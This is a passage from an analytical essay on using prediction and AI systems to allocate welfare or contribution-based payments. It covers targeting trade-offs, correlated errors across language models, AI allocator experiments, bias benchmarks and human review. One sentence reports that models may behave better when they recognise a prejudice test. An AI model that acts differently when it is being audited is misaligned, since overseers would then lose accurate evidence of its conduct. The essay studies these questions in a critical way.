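A hypothetical council has £100,000 to give away in grants of £100, and scoring all its residents would cost £20,000. Perfect scoring would leave enough for 800 grants, all to people in need, while skipping it would allow 1,000 grants in the poorest neighbourhoods. Scoring reaches more people in need only if fewer than 80% of those neighbourhoods' residents are in need. At 90%, the unscored grants would reach 900 people in need, and at 60% they would reach 600. Scoring is easier to justify with a £1 million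 budget, because the same £20,000 would be only 2% of it and grants by neighbourhood would have to spread into better-off areas.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, prove that scoring individuals works better than aiding the worst-off groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. This holds even if the purchased predictions are perfect. They illustrated the result with American school districts, using household income as the proxy for welfare and assuming that prediction takes 20% of the budget. Aiding whole districts worked better around Los Angeles and in New York State, where districts differ greatly, but scoring individuals worked better in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's.

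These comparisons give the group method an advantage. Shirali and colleagues assume that local administrators, such as school officials, can avoid giving aid to their best-off 30% at no cost. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, object that this amounts to scoring individuals without counting the cost. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) makes a similar criticism. When Jacobsen and Kohli drop the assumption, so that everyone in a chosen group receives aid, the group method still does better if budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high or individual need is hard to predict. Averaging over a group cancels out much of the unpredictability in individual need.

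Jacobsen and Kohli's formula gives the most that assessing one person can cost before scoring individuals becomes worse than allocating aid by group. Suppose half the population is well off, the budget covers a fifth of the population, and inequality between groups is 0.4 on a Gini index where 0 means that every group has the same share of well-off people. The limit is then about 9% of the aid that person would receive. It rises to 20% if the groups are all alike, and to about 26% if inequality stays at 0.4 but the budget covers three-fifths of the population. These limits are based on worst-case losses in large populations, so a particular scheme could do better or worse. Jacobsen and Kohli also required that no one person's data noticeably affect what others receive, which makes it harder to work out from the allocation who is poor, but this hardly changed which method was better.

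How accurate the scores need to be depends partly on what else the money could do. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) formally compares better prediction with other uses of the money, such as helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies this comparison to offices that look for the people in greatest need. Suppose an office can screen 20% of a population to find its worst-off 20%, and its model explains a quarter of the variation in how people fare. By the paper's formula, the office will find about 44% of them. Screening 40% of the population raises this to 69%, while improving the model to explain 45% of the variation raises it only to 54%. The extra screening is therefore better value unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

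Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. Better prediction was worth more only when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for job counselling but not for a fraud check, where a false positive can make a person lose their income.

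Rough information may also be enough. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that very coarse estimates of how much each group would benefit can still lead to a nearly optimal allocation. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that when inequality is high, postponing aid to improve predictions can leave people worse off overall.

Torry calculated that only 1.2% of people would fail Atkinson's participation test. If so, even an assessor that never made a mistake would save money only if it cost less than 1.2% of the payments. A government might still want the test to influence how people behave or vote, but the allocation models include neither effect. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), a planner needs well-specified goals before applying this kind of analysis, and a contribution scheme has none until people agree on what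 counts as a contribution.

### Do people deserve what they contribute?

Some people would want income to follow contribution even if measuring it wasted money, because they think those who contribute more deserve more. The American economist Gregory Mankiw defends a version of this view in *Defending the One Percent* (2013). He argues that pay should match contribution, and that it roughly does in a competitive economy without serious distortions, since workers earn the value of their marginal product. The view has intuitive appeal, as most people would object if a colleague who did nothing took an equal share of a bonus.

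The example of C and D makes it hard to argue that people deserve their marginal product. C's measured contribution fell because someone else could do the same work, and it seems strange to say that C now deserves less. The philosopher John Rawls argued more broadly in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve the talents they were born with or the families that brought them up, so they can't straightforwardly deserve everything those advantages earn them. A defender of desert could propose rewarding effort instead, but effort is even harder to observe than output. Hayek favored markets but did not think they reward merit. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he held that market pay reflects the value of a service to other people, and that a society in which some authority matched incomes to its own idea of merit would not be free.

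The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the state ranking its citizens. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) criticizes egalitarians who want the state to compensate people for bad luck, including a lack of talent. She argues that the state would have to officially tell some citizens that they are inferior, and she imagines the insulting letters that would come with their cheques. She also doubts that anyone can trace output to individuals without first making a moral decision about whom to credit. Her example is Michael Jordan, who could not score so many baskets if nobody swept the court.

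Anderson accepts that an able-bodied adult's income may depend on working, provided that work is available and the person has no overriding duty such as caring for children. A yes-or-no test as broad as Atkinson's is fairly close to this condition. A system that pays people more for higher scores is much further from it, because citizens see their worth to society ranked against their neighbours'.

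Supporters of scoring can answer that wages already rank people, and leave out those who care for relatives without pay. A public score could give these carers money and recognition that they have never had from the market. The disagreement is partly about who does the ranking. Someone whose employer pays them a low wage can blame the employer, the trade or the times, but a low contribution score would come from the state, in the name of everyone else, and would be presented as a judgment of the person.

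## Who sets the objective, and what happens when one assessor judges everyone

Before software can score anyone, somebody has to decide what the score is for, and that decision favours some people over others. Suppose a benefit office has 1,000 staff hours to spend this month and each case takes one hour. From the same records, its analysts can identify 1,000 claimants who seem to earn more than they reported, 1,000 claimants without savings whom the office has probably underpaid, and 1,000 residents who seem entitled to a benefit but have never claimed it. The office has time for only 1,000 of these 3,000 cases.

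| Group that staff review | Overpayments stopped each month | People helped out of hardship | New claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected overpayments | £60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected underpayments | £0 | 700 | 0 |
| Entitled people who haven't claimed | £0 | 200 | 600 |

An office that wants to minimise overpayments will spend its hours on the first group, one that wants to minimise hardship will choose the second, and one that wants to maximise take-up will choose the third. The records and predictions are the same in all three cases. An office that wants a mixture has to decide how much each aim is worth relative to the others. Moving staff from the first group to the second gives up £60,000 to help 700 people out of hardship, or about £86 each, and no data can show whether that is worth it.

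Choosing a decision threshold also means deciding how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative. An essay about software that predicts child abuse, published in the online journal Cato Unbound, argues that data scientists should not make this choice on society's behalf.

### Who can set the objective

A legislature can set the objective in law, as Congress did when it tied states' food-aid costs to their error rates. Legislators debate in public and voters can replace them, but laws rarely specify how much of one goal to give up for another. Ministry officials therefore make much of the decision when they choose the proxy and the threshold. If the ministry buys its software, the vendor chooses the default settings and perhaps the training data. A vendor that trains a model only on past fraud cases directs the office toward people like those it caught before, possibly without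 anyone there noticing. A platform's owner can set the objective alone and change it overnight.

When the assessor is a language model, its developer also helps set the objective. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. If an office asks such a model whether a claimant deserves a hardship payment, its answer will depend partly on preferences those people expressed about quite different questions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that this method does little to address how to combine the views of people who disagree. Earlier research they cite found that the method can give minority groups less weight.

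The people affected could instead vote on the objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each person's preferences as a set of weights on the features of a decision, such as money saved or days spent waiting. What person *n* gains from a model is then

gain(*n*) = the sum, over every feature *k*, of [the weight *n* gives to *k* × the amount of *k* that the model's decisions deliver]

where the amount is relative to choosing at random. The total gain is highest when the model follows everyone's average weights. But an average rewards exaggeration. Suppose three residents rate the importance of hardship from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 2 and 5. The average is 3. If the third resident claims to think 10, the average rises to 4.7, much closer to the 5 she wants.

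Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if people vote separately on each choice the model will face, because a vote records which option someone prefers and not how strongly. They also show how to maximise the total gain while limiting the harm to any person or group. These results assume that weights on a fixed list of features can capture what people want. Whoever writes the list still has a lot of power, since any feature left off it gets no weight.

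### Five assessors or one

The choice of objective matters more when one assessor judges everyone. Suppose people can apply to five funds for support, and each fund's assessor wrongly refuses 10% of those who qualify. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, that chance is one in ten.

Among 100,000 qualified people, independent assessors leave one person with no support, while a shared model leaves 10,000. Both arrangements produce 50,000 wrongful refusals. Independent assessors spread them over about 41,000 people, nearly all of whom get support from another fund. The shared model refuses the same 10,000 people at all five funds.

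Benefit claimants usually have only one office to apply to, but a claim can be decided more than once. If the first decision, the internal review and the appeal are independent and each wrongly refuses 10% of qualified claimants, one in 1,000 loses at all three. If the reviewer and the appeal panel rely on the model that made the first decision and repeat its errors, one in ten does.

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing one crop everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected from job after job. He learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that such systematic exclusion is wrong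 even when the people it shuts out have no race, sex or other social group in common. They proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending.

A shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice instead of a fresh opinion from a separate evaluator. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*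 (2026), using a closely related model, finds that the loss is limited. This research concerns picking the best people from a pool, so it applies more to a fund that rewards top contributors than to a benefit for everyone who qualifies.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Five funds could each buy a model from a different company, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

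Kim and colleagues also had language models rank real CVs for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms using a mix of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those rejected by every firm may have been unsuited to the job.

A standard formula converts shared error into a number of independent votes. For *k* assessors whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical,

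effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member.

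Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Weaker open models made different mistakes. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, though the three leading models on their own reached 93%.

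A correlation of 0.56 could remove most of the protection in the five-fund example. If all five funds made a common decision in 56% of cases and decided separately in the rest, about 5,600 of the 100,000 qualified people would get nothing from any fund. The correlation alone doesn't determine that number, though. In another pattern with the same correlation, about 9,700 people are refused by exactly three funds and about 5,200 by exactly four, but nobody is refused by all five.

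These measurements depend on what counts as a coincidence. Two students who both miss the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model in the analysis looks like a hard question. For example, OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models.

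Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty in other ways, one by how much people disagreed and the other by how weaker models performed. Most of the shared error remained after accounting for difficulty. The cause of the error hardly matters to a claimant, because difficult cases often involve people with unusual files, and if a file is difficult for every model, every fund may refuse the claim.

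Training can also give models a common bias that no developer chose. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time.

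Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what an employer wants. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants, and after post-training the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The models saw short lists of traits instead of full CVs, so the rates in real hiring could differ.

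### The case for a single rule

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the danger of exclusion. If 120 people apply for 100 jobs, 20 will not get one whether employers use one algorithm or fifty, because each employer works down its list until it has filled its posts. The same people need not miss out every year either, since any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work.

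Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge an exception to the argument. If every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people will find a job when the algorithms differ. They consider this unrealistic for hiring, because the number of jobs would then depend on the number of algorithms. A benefit without a cap does work this way, however, because the office pays everyone who passes the test, and refusing one person does not free a place for another. A contribution fund that divides a fixed sum is closer to the job market, since money that one person wrongly loses goes to the others. But if the fund scored the same people with the same model every month, it would still lose its protection against repeated mistakes.

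Replacing software with caseworkers would not remove arbitrary decisions. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of qualified claimants, while in an office of 100 caseworkers, half wrongly refuse 2% and half refuse 18%. The office's average is also 10%, but a claimant's risk is nine times as high with a caseworker from the second group, and she can't tell which group hers belongs to. The model at least treats identical claims the same way.

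A single assessor's mistakes are also easier to correct. If a written rule wrongly refuses anyone with two part-time jobs, an auditor needs to find the fault only once. The office can then change the rule and rerun its stored claims to find everyone it should have paid. If 100 caseworkers had each made different mistakes, nobody could make that list. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect, because the results follow directly from one ranking.

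*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that governments promise to remove caseworkers' subjectivity but often build existing bias into the software. This is a reason to check the rule before using it on everyone. A language model is harder to check because it has no written rule that an auditor can read and strike out. Auditors can still test it with pairs of cases that differ in one respect, as Bone and colleagues did with age, but retraining the model to fix one fault may change its other decisions.

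### How the power to judge concentrates

A correctable error will persist if nobody outside the agency can find it or force a change. Secrecy is the simplest obstacle, because claimants can't object to criteria they have never seen. This leaves few outside checks on the agency's evaluative power, which is its ability to decide what counts as a valid claim or good conduct and to attach money to that judgement.

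Dependence on a vendor can keep an agency from switching even when it is dissatisfied. Suppose a rival's model would agree with the current one on 95% of 100,000 claims. Switching would change the decision for 5,000 people, and staff would have to explain each change. If the agency has also let go of the caseworkers who knew how to decide claims by hand, staying with the vendor will usually be easier, and the vendor's choices will remain in force after the officials who approved them have left.

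People can escape a bad assessor if they have other income. If a payer cuts a payment by a fifth, someone who gets a tenth of their money from that payer loses 2% of their income. Someone who relies on that payer for everything loses 20% and can't threaten to leave. A single payer that scores conduct could also lower the scores of people who campaign against it, and those people would have little to live on while they contested the decision.

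Workers today have some protection because employers and governments need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need keeps states responsive as much as elections do, and perhaps more. States have relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI replaces most human work and states live on taxes from AI profits, those reasons weaken. Strikes lose their force, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy. People would then find it much harder to fight a low contribution score, since they would have no leverage over the state except their vote.

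This forecast concerns a kind of economy that does not yet exist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Votes may also have more influence than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Pensioners in many democracies have protected their payments long after leaving work, although those states still need taxes from other people's work.

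## Experiments and surveys with AI as the allocator

People can also choose an objective by trying several payment rules and voting for the one they want to keep. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this in an online game played for small sums of money (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). They trained an AI to design a payment rule that would win a vote, and players preferred the AI's rule to three that people had designed.

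### The investment game

In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a payment rule then divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the version of the game. The larger amount was assigned at random rather than earned.

The three human-designed rules follow well-known positions on fair distribution. The strict egalitarian rule gives each of the four players a quarter of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player put in. If the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in both of their 2 coins, the 11 coins grow to 17.6. The richer player then gets 4.4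 coins under the strict egalitarian rule, 8 under the libertarian rule and about 2.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule.

| Rule | Payout to the player with 10 coins | Payout to each player with 2 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each of the three rules had a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time, because people could keep their coins and still collect a quarter of what the others had put in. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the poorer players far behind. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon gave more, but the richer player did not, which left less to share.

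Training an AI on live players would have taken far too many games, so Koster and colleagues used records from about 4,000 people in pilot games to build virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people contribute. A virtual player voted for whichever rule paid it more relative to its coins, because this had best predicted how real people voted. The AI then tested rules on the virtual players and adjusted the rules to win more votes.

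The AI's rule rewards players for the share of their coins they contribute, much as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New players spent ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share preferring the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
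| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The rule trained on self-interested players mostly paid the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were too lenient with richer players who contributed little, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

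The AI's share of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. It won 64.5% when all four had 10 coins, but only 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half, when three of them had 2. With equal coins, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules pay the same, so the AI's advantage there probably came from its penalty for people who gave little.

The game measured contributions in coins, but a contribution fund would have no agreed unit for what people add to a society. The AI's rule also depends on how much each person could have given, which outside the game varies with health, skill, free time and family duties. People would have a reason to understate how much they could give. In the example above, if the richer player could pass as having only 5 coins, the liberal egalitarian rule would pay her 4.4 coins instead of 2.5.

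The electorate also favoured redistribution because every unequal group had three poorer players and one richer one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could let a majority get its way at a minority's expense. Players didn't know whether a person or an AI was dividing the money, and the researchers suspect some would have voted differently if they had. The experiment took under half an hour and paid at most £8, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave if their rent depended on the rule. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support government by AI.

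### A pool that can run dry

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have since applied similar methods to auctions and tax policy. The closest successor to the investment game is *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 4,952 people. The allocator distributes money from a pool of 200 units to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40% before it enters the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the total that players took home, without any votes.

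When the allocator shared the pool equally, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds, because too many players kept everything. When it paid people in proportion to what they had last given back, 60% of games lasted, but none with all four players still receiving money. Anyone who gave back nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to give back and were permanently excluded.

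Under the AI, 65% of games lasted, and in 55% of those all four players were still taking part. Players took home about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. The AI cut off people who gave nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when money was short.

The researchers then wrote a simple formula to imitate this behaviour:

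fraction shared equally = (units in the pool / 200)²²

Under the formula, the allocator shares part of the pool equally and pays out the rest in proportion to what each player last gave back. A full pool is shared entirely equally, but the equal part falls to about a tenth at 180 units and almost nothing at 100. In one experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI. They later earned somewhat more under a retrained AI, but their earnings were less equal. Players still preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. However, they had read a clear description of how the formula worked and only a vague statement of the AI's aims, so the explanation may have influenced their preference as much as the formula itself.

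A benefit that stops after one bad score could shut people out in the same way as the proportional rule if they need the money to do what the score measures. For example, a volunteer who loses a payment for missing a week can't earn it back if she can't afford the bus fare without it.

### Language models that share out work

In these games people could have written down the AI's rule, at least roughly. A language model that makes one allocation decision after another may follow no fixed rule at all. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out work to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of varying ability. The work was a series of factual and mathematical questions, arranged in 63 sequences so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout each one. A recipient's "welfare" was the number of questions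 it received, standing in for job opportunities. The score multiplies two quantities:

score = (1 − Gini index of questions received) × (questions answered correctly / cost of the answers)

The cost depends on how long the answers are. An allocator that always picks the most able recipients does well on cost but badly on equality.

DeepSeek-V3 came first with 30.1, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting came last with 18.0. Being good at conversation did not help. DeepSeek-V3 ranked 25th on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked joint first there but 19th as an allocator. Giving each question to whichever recipient had received the fewest scored 36.5, more than any model, and choosing at random scored 27.6, more than 15 of the 20 models. Every model spread the work less equally than random choice did.

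Part of this gap may arise because the models could look back at only the last three turns. Some also relied too much on the initial ability ratings and too little on how recipients had performed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking matters less than how easily their decisions shifted.

When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. An agency that shortened a model's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets what. In another test, the researchers threatened the model with penalties for inequality or offered it rewards for equality. Either approach raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and cut efficiency by 6 or 7 points, on a scale where the models had scored between 35 and 69. The threats and offers were in the model's standing instructions,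 which the operator controls, so the test shows how an operator could steer allocations but not whether recipients could.

The ranking also depends on the objective Shi and colleagues chose. Hunyuan-TurboS would come first among the models if only efficiency counted, and Kimi-K2 would if only equality counted. The recipients were programs with no needs, so equality here means an equal number of questions. An allocator of real work might have good reason to give more to a person with three children and no savings.

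### Blame for needing help

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 language models on 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, similar to those a hardship fund might receive. The appeals were modelled on campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. The models rated appeals from 1 to 5, ranked them by priority and divided $10,000 among several applicants. The appeals gave different reasons for the need. In one set, the applicant had lost a job because of weak sales, had quit to look for something better, or had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

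When dividing the money, the models gave $469 more on average to people whose trouble came from outside causes than to people who had made a choice that went wrong. The second group got $691 more than applicants with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Adding that the applicant was now in treatment or had taken a similar step raised the award by $795. Lukk points out that these differences match those found in surveys of how the public judges people who ask for help, and doubts that an allocation system should copy them.

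The models judged whether applicants were to blame for their need, not what they had contributed. None of the appeals varied what applicants had done for other people, although surveys find that this too affects whom the public considers deserving. The $795 also came from a statement that no model could check and that applicants to a real fund would soon learn to include.

Applicants' names mattered far less, and the direction of their effect varied with the task. The models gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants with equivalent appeals when rating appeals one at a time, but placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower when ranking appeals side by side. The typical model split the money equally every time if the appeals were identical except for the names. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the appeals also differed in other ways to make the test harder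 to spot.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test for prejudice. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined this with five newer models and 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care. The models always tied otherwise identical applications, even when the only difference was a hobby, so such ties alone are not evidence of hidden prejudice. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any measured effect of a name.

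Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's only for hiring, and prejudice could still exist in places they didn't test. A name is also a weaker clue to a person's background than a dialect, a photograph or a file that mentions a mosque.

### Setting pay and scoring colleagues

Differences by sex are clearer in advice about pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), researchers asked language models 6,000 times what salary a job-seeker should aim for. The models recommended an average of $2,408 more for men. The gap appeared in all six combinations of occupation and age, and again in a larger test where only the name indicated the person's sex.

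*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with identical CVs in which the models favoured female names for hiring but recommended lower pay for them. Lukk cites an earlier audit in which other models showed the same pattern. An employer who checked only a model's shortlists would miss the difference in pay.

The salary figures are advice to a worker about what to ask for, so they don't show what an employer's system would pay. Men earn more than women on average, and a model may have learned this from its training text. Its recommendation could then match market pay and still be wrong about what the person's work is worth. People who object to market pay would gain nothing from a contribution score that copied it.

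Language models have also scored how well people work together, a task closer to a performance review. *CLARA* (2026) compares a model's scores with those of human experts on seven aspects of collaboration, including Contribution, using a 100-point scale. Overall, the model's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.8 points, while the experts differed from one another by 10.3. For Contribution, the model differed from the average by 9.0 points, more than the 7.2 points by which the experts differed from one another.

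Even the overall result is less favourable to the model than it looks, because averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. Most scorers will therefore come closer to the average than to another individual. The model also used a narrower range of scores than the experts on most aspects. If an employer sets a score threshold for a bonus, this bunching means that a point or two can decide the bonus for many people.

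Because the experts' judgments are the standard here, agreement with them shows that a model can reproduce a professional judgment of conduct in a group, where everyone has seen the same discussion. It doesn't show whether the experts were right about who contributed, or how to compare people across different groups.

### Judging real case files

Real case files at benefit and housing offices are longer and messier than invented appeals. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used assessments of homeless people in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The researchers had a model repeatedly choose the more vulnerable of two households, then turned these choices into a ranking. They did this twice with each of two models.

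The rankings from two runs of the same model agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, so a household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the office used. Agreement with the two scoring systems that St. Louis used was close to zero, between −0.20 and 0.22.

Both models were small even at the time, because confidentiality prevented Pokharel and colleagues from sending the files to an outside company. Much stronger models may not show the same instability, but an office with the same privacy rules would face the same restriction. The official scores are also an imperfect standard. For families and young people, they were little better than chance at predicting who eventually received intensive housing help, partly because that depends on what housing is available.

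Finding the relevant facts can also be hard. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested, with a large Canadian child welfare agency, whether language models could follow a family's progress through its case notes. The models could trace broad themes over time but could not reliably identify notes about the family's agreed goals, especially in complicated cases, where doing so takes a social worker's judgment. Missing a note matters more when a model allocates support than when it summarises a case, because a family could lose support if the model overlooks evidence of progress.

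### What human reviewers do with advice

Human review is the usual safeguard against such errors, but it works only if reviewers overrule bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments in the Netherlands tested for this by showing people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with the rest of the evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's.

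The experimenters did find that members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the source of the prediction. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but other differences between civil servants and the public could also explain the result. The experiment doesn't show whether such alertness lasts.

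Human reviewers can make a fair system's results unfair if they accept its decisions more often for one group than for another. Suppose a model wrongly flags 500 correct claims from each of two groups, and reviewers clear 60% of them in one group and 40% in the other. That leaves 200 wrongly refused claims in the first group and 300 in the second. An audit of the model alone would miss this difference because the model treated both groups alike.

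In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers could catch a model's mistakes, but would also resist it when it was right and they were wrong. Reviewers who accept only what they already believed add less protection against errors than a second independent assessor would.

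Interviews have found similar results. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked front-line officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined a tool's output with their own judgment, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. But officials may not notice or admit when they defer, and a rushed reviewer with a target to meet might behave differently from one in an experiment.

A score can also push reviewers in opposite directions. Pokharel and colleagues describe an experiment in which 458 people chose which of two homeless households should get longer-term housing. Some favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, because it needed more help, and others favoured the one with better prospects. Risk scores moved undecided people towards the household with better prospects and strengthened the leanings of everyone else. Unless an agency says what the housing is for,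 reviewers can use the same score to justify giving it to either household.

### What claimants will accept

The largest body of evidence on public attitudes compares people who receive benefits with people who don't. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Participants considered an AI that decided claims faster than public servants but wrongly refused more of them, then rated who they wanted to decide, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

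In a representative American sample, people would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner. In a British sample asked about Universal Credit, people would accept 5 points more. The difference may come from the questions, because a week was an eighth of the American waiting time and a quarter of the British one. When the British participants compared an AI and a public servant who were equally fast and accurate, they slightly preferred the public servant.

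The figures are hard to turn into policy because their wording is ambiguous. Participants read, for example, that the AI made "5% more false rejections than public servants". If public servants wrongly refuse 1,000 of every 10,000 qualified applicants, that could mean another 50 wrongful refusals or, if the 5% means percentage points, another 500. The survey can show that people will trade some accuracy for speed, but not how many wrongful refusals they would tolerate.

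Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. These gaps are modest, but the average from a representative survey would still mostly reflect the views of non-claimants. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants' average.

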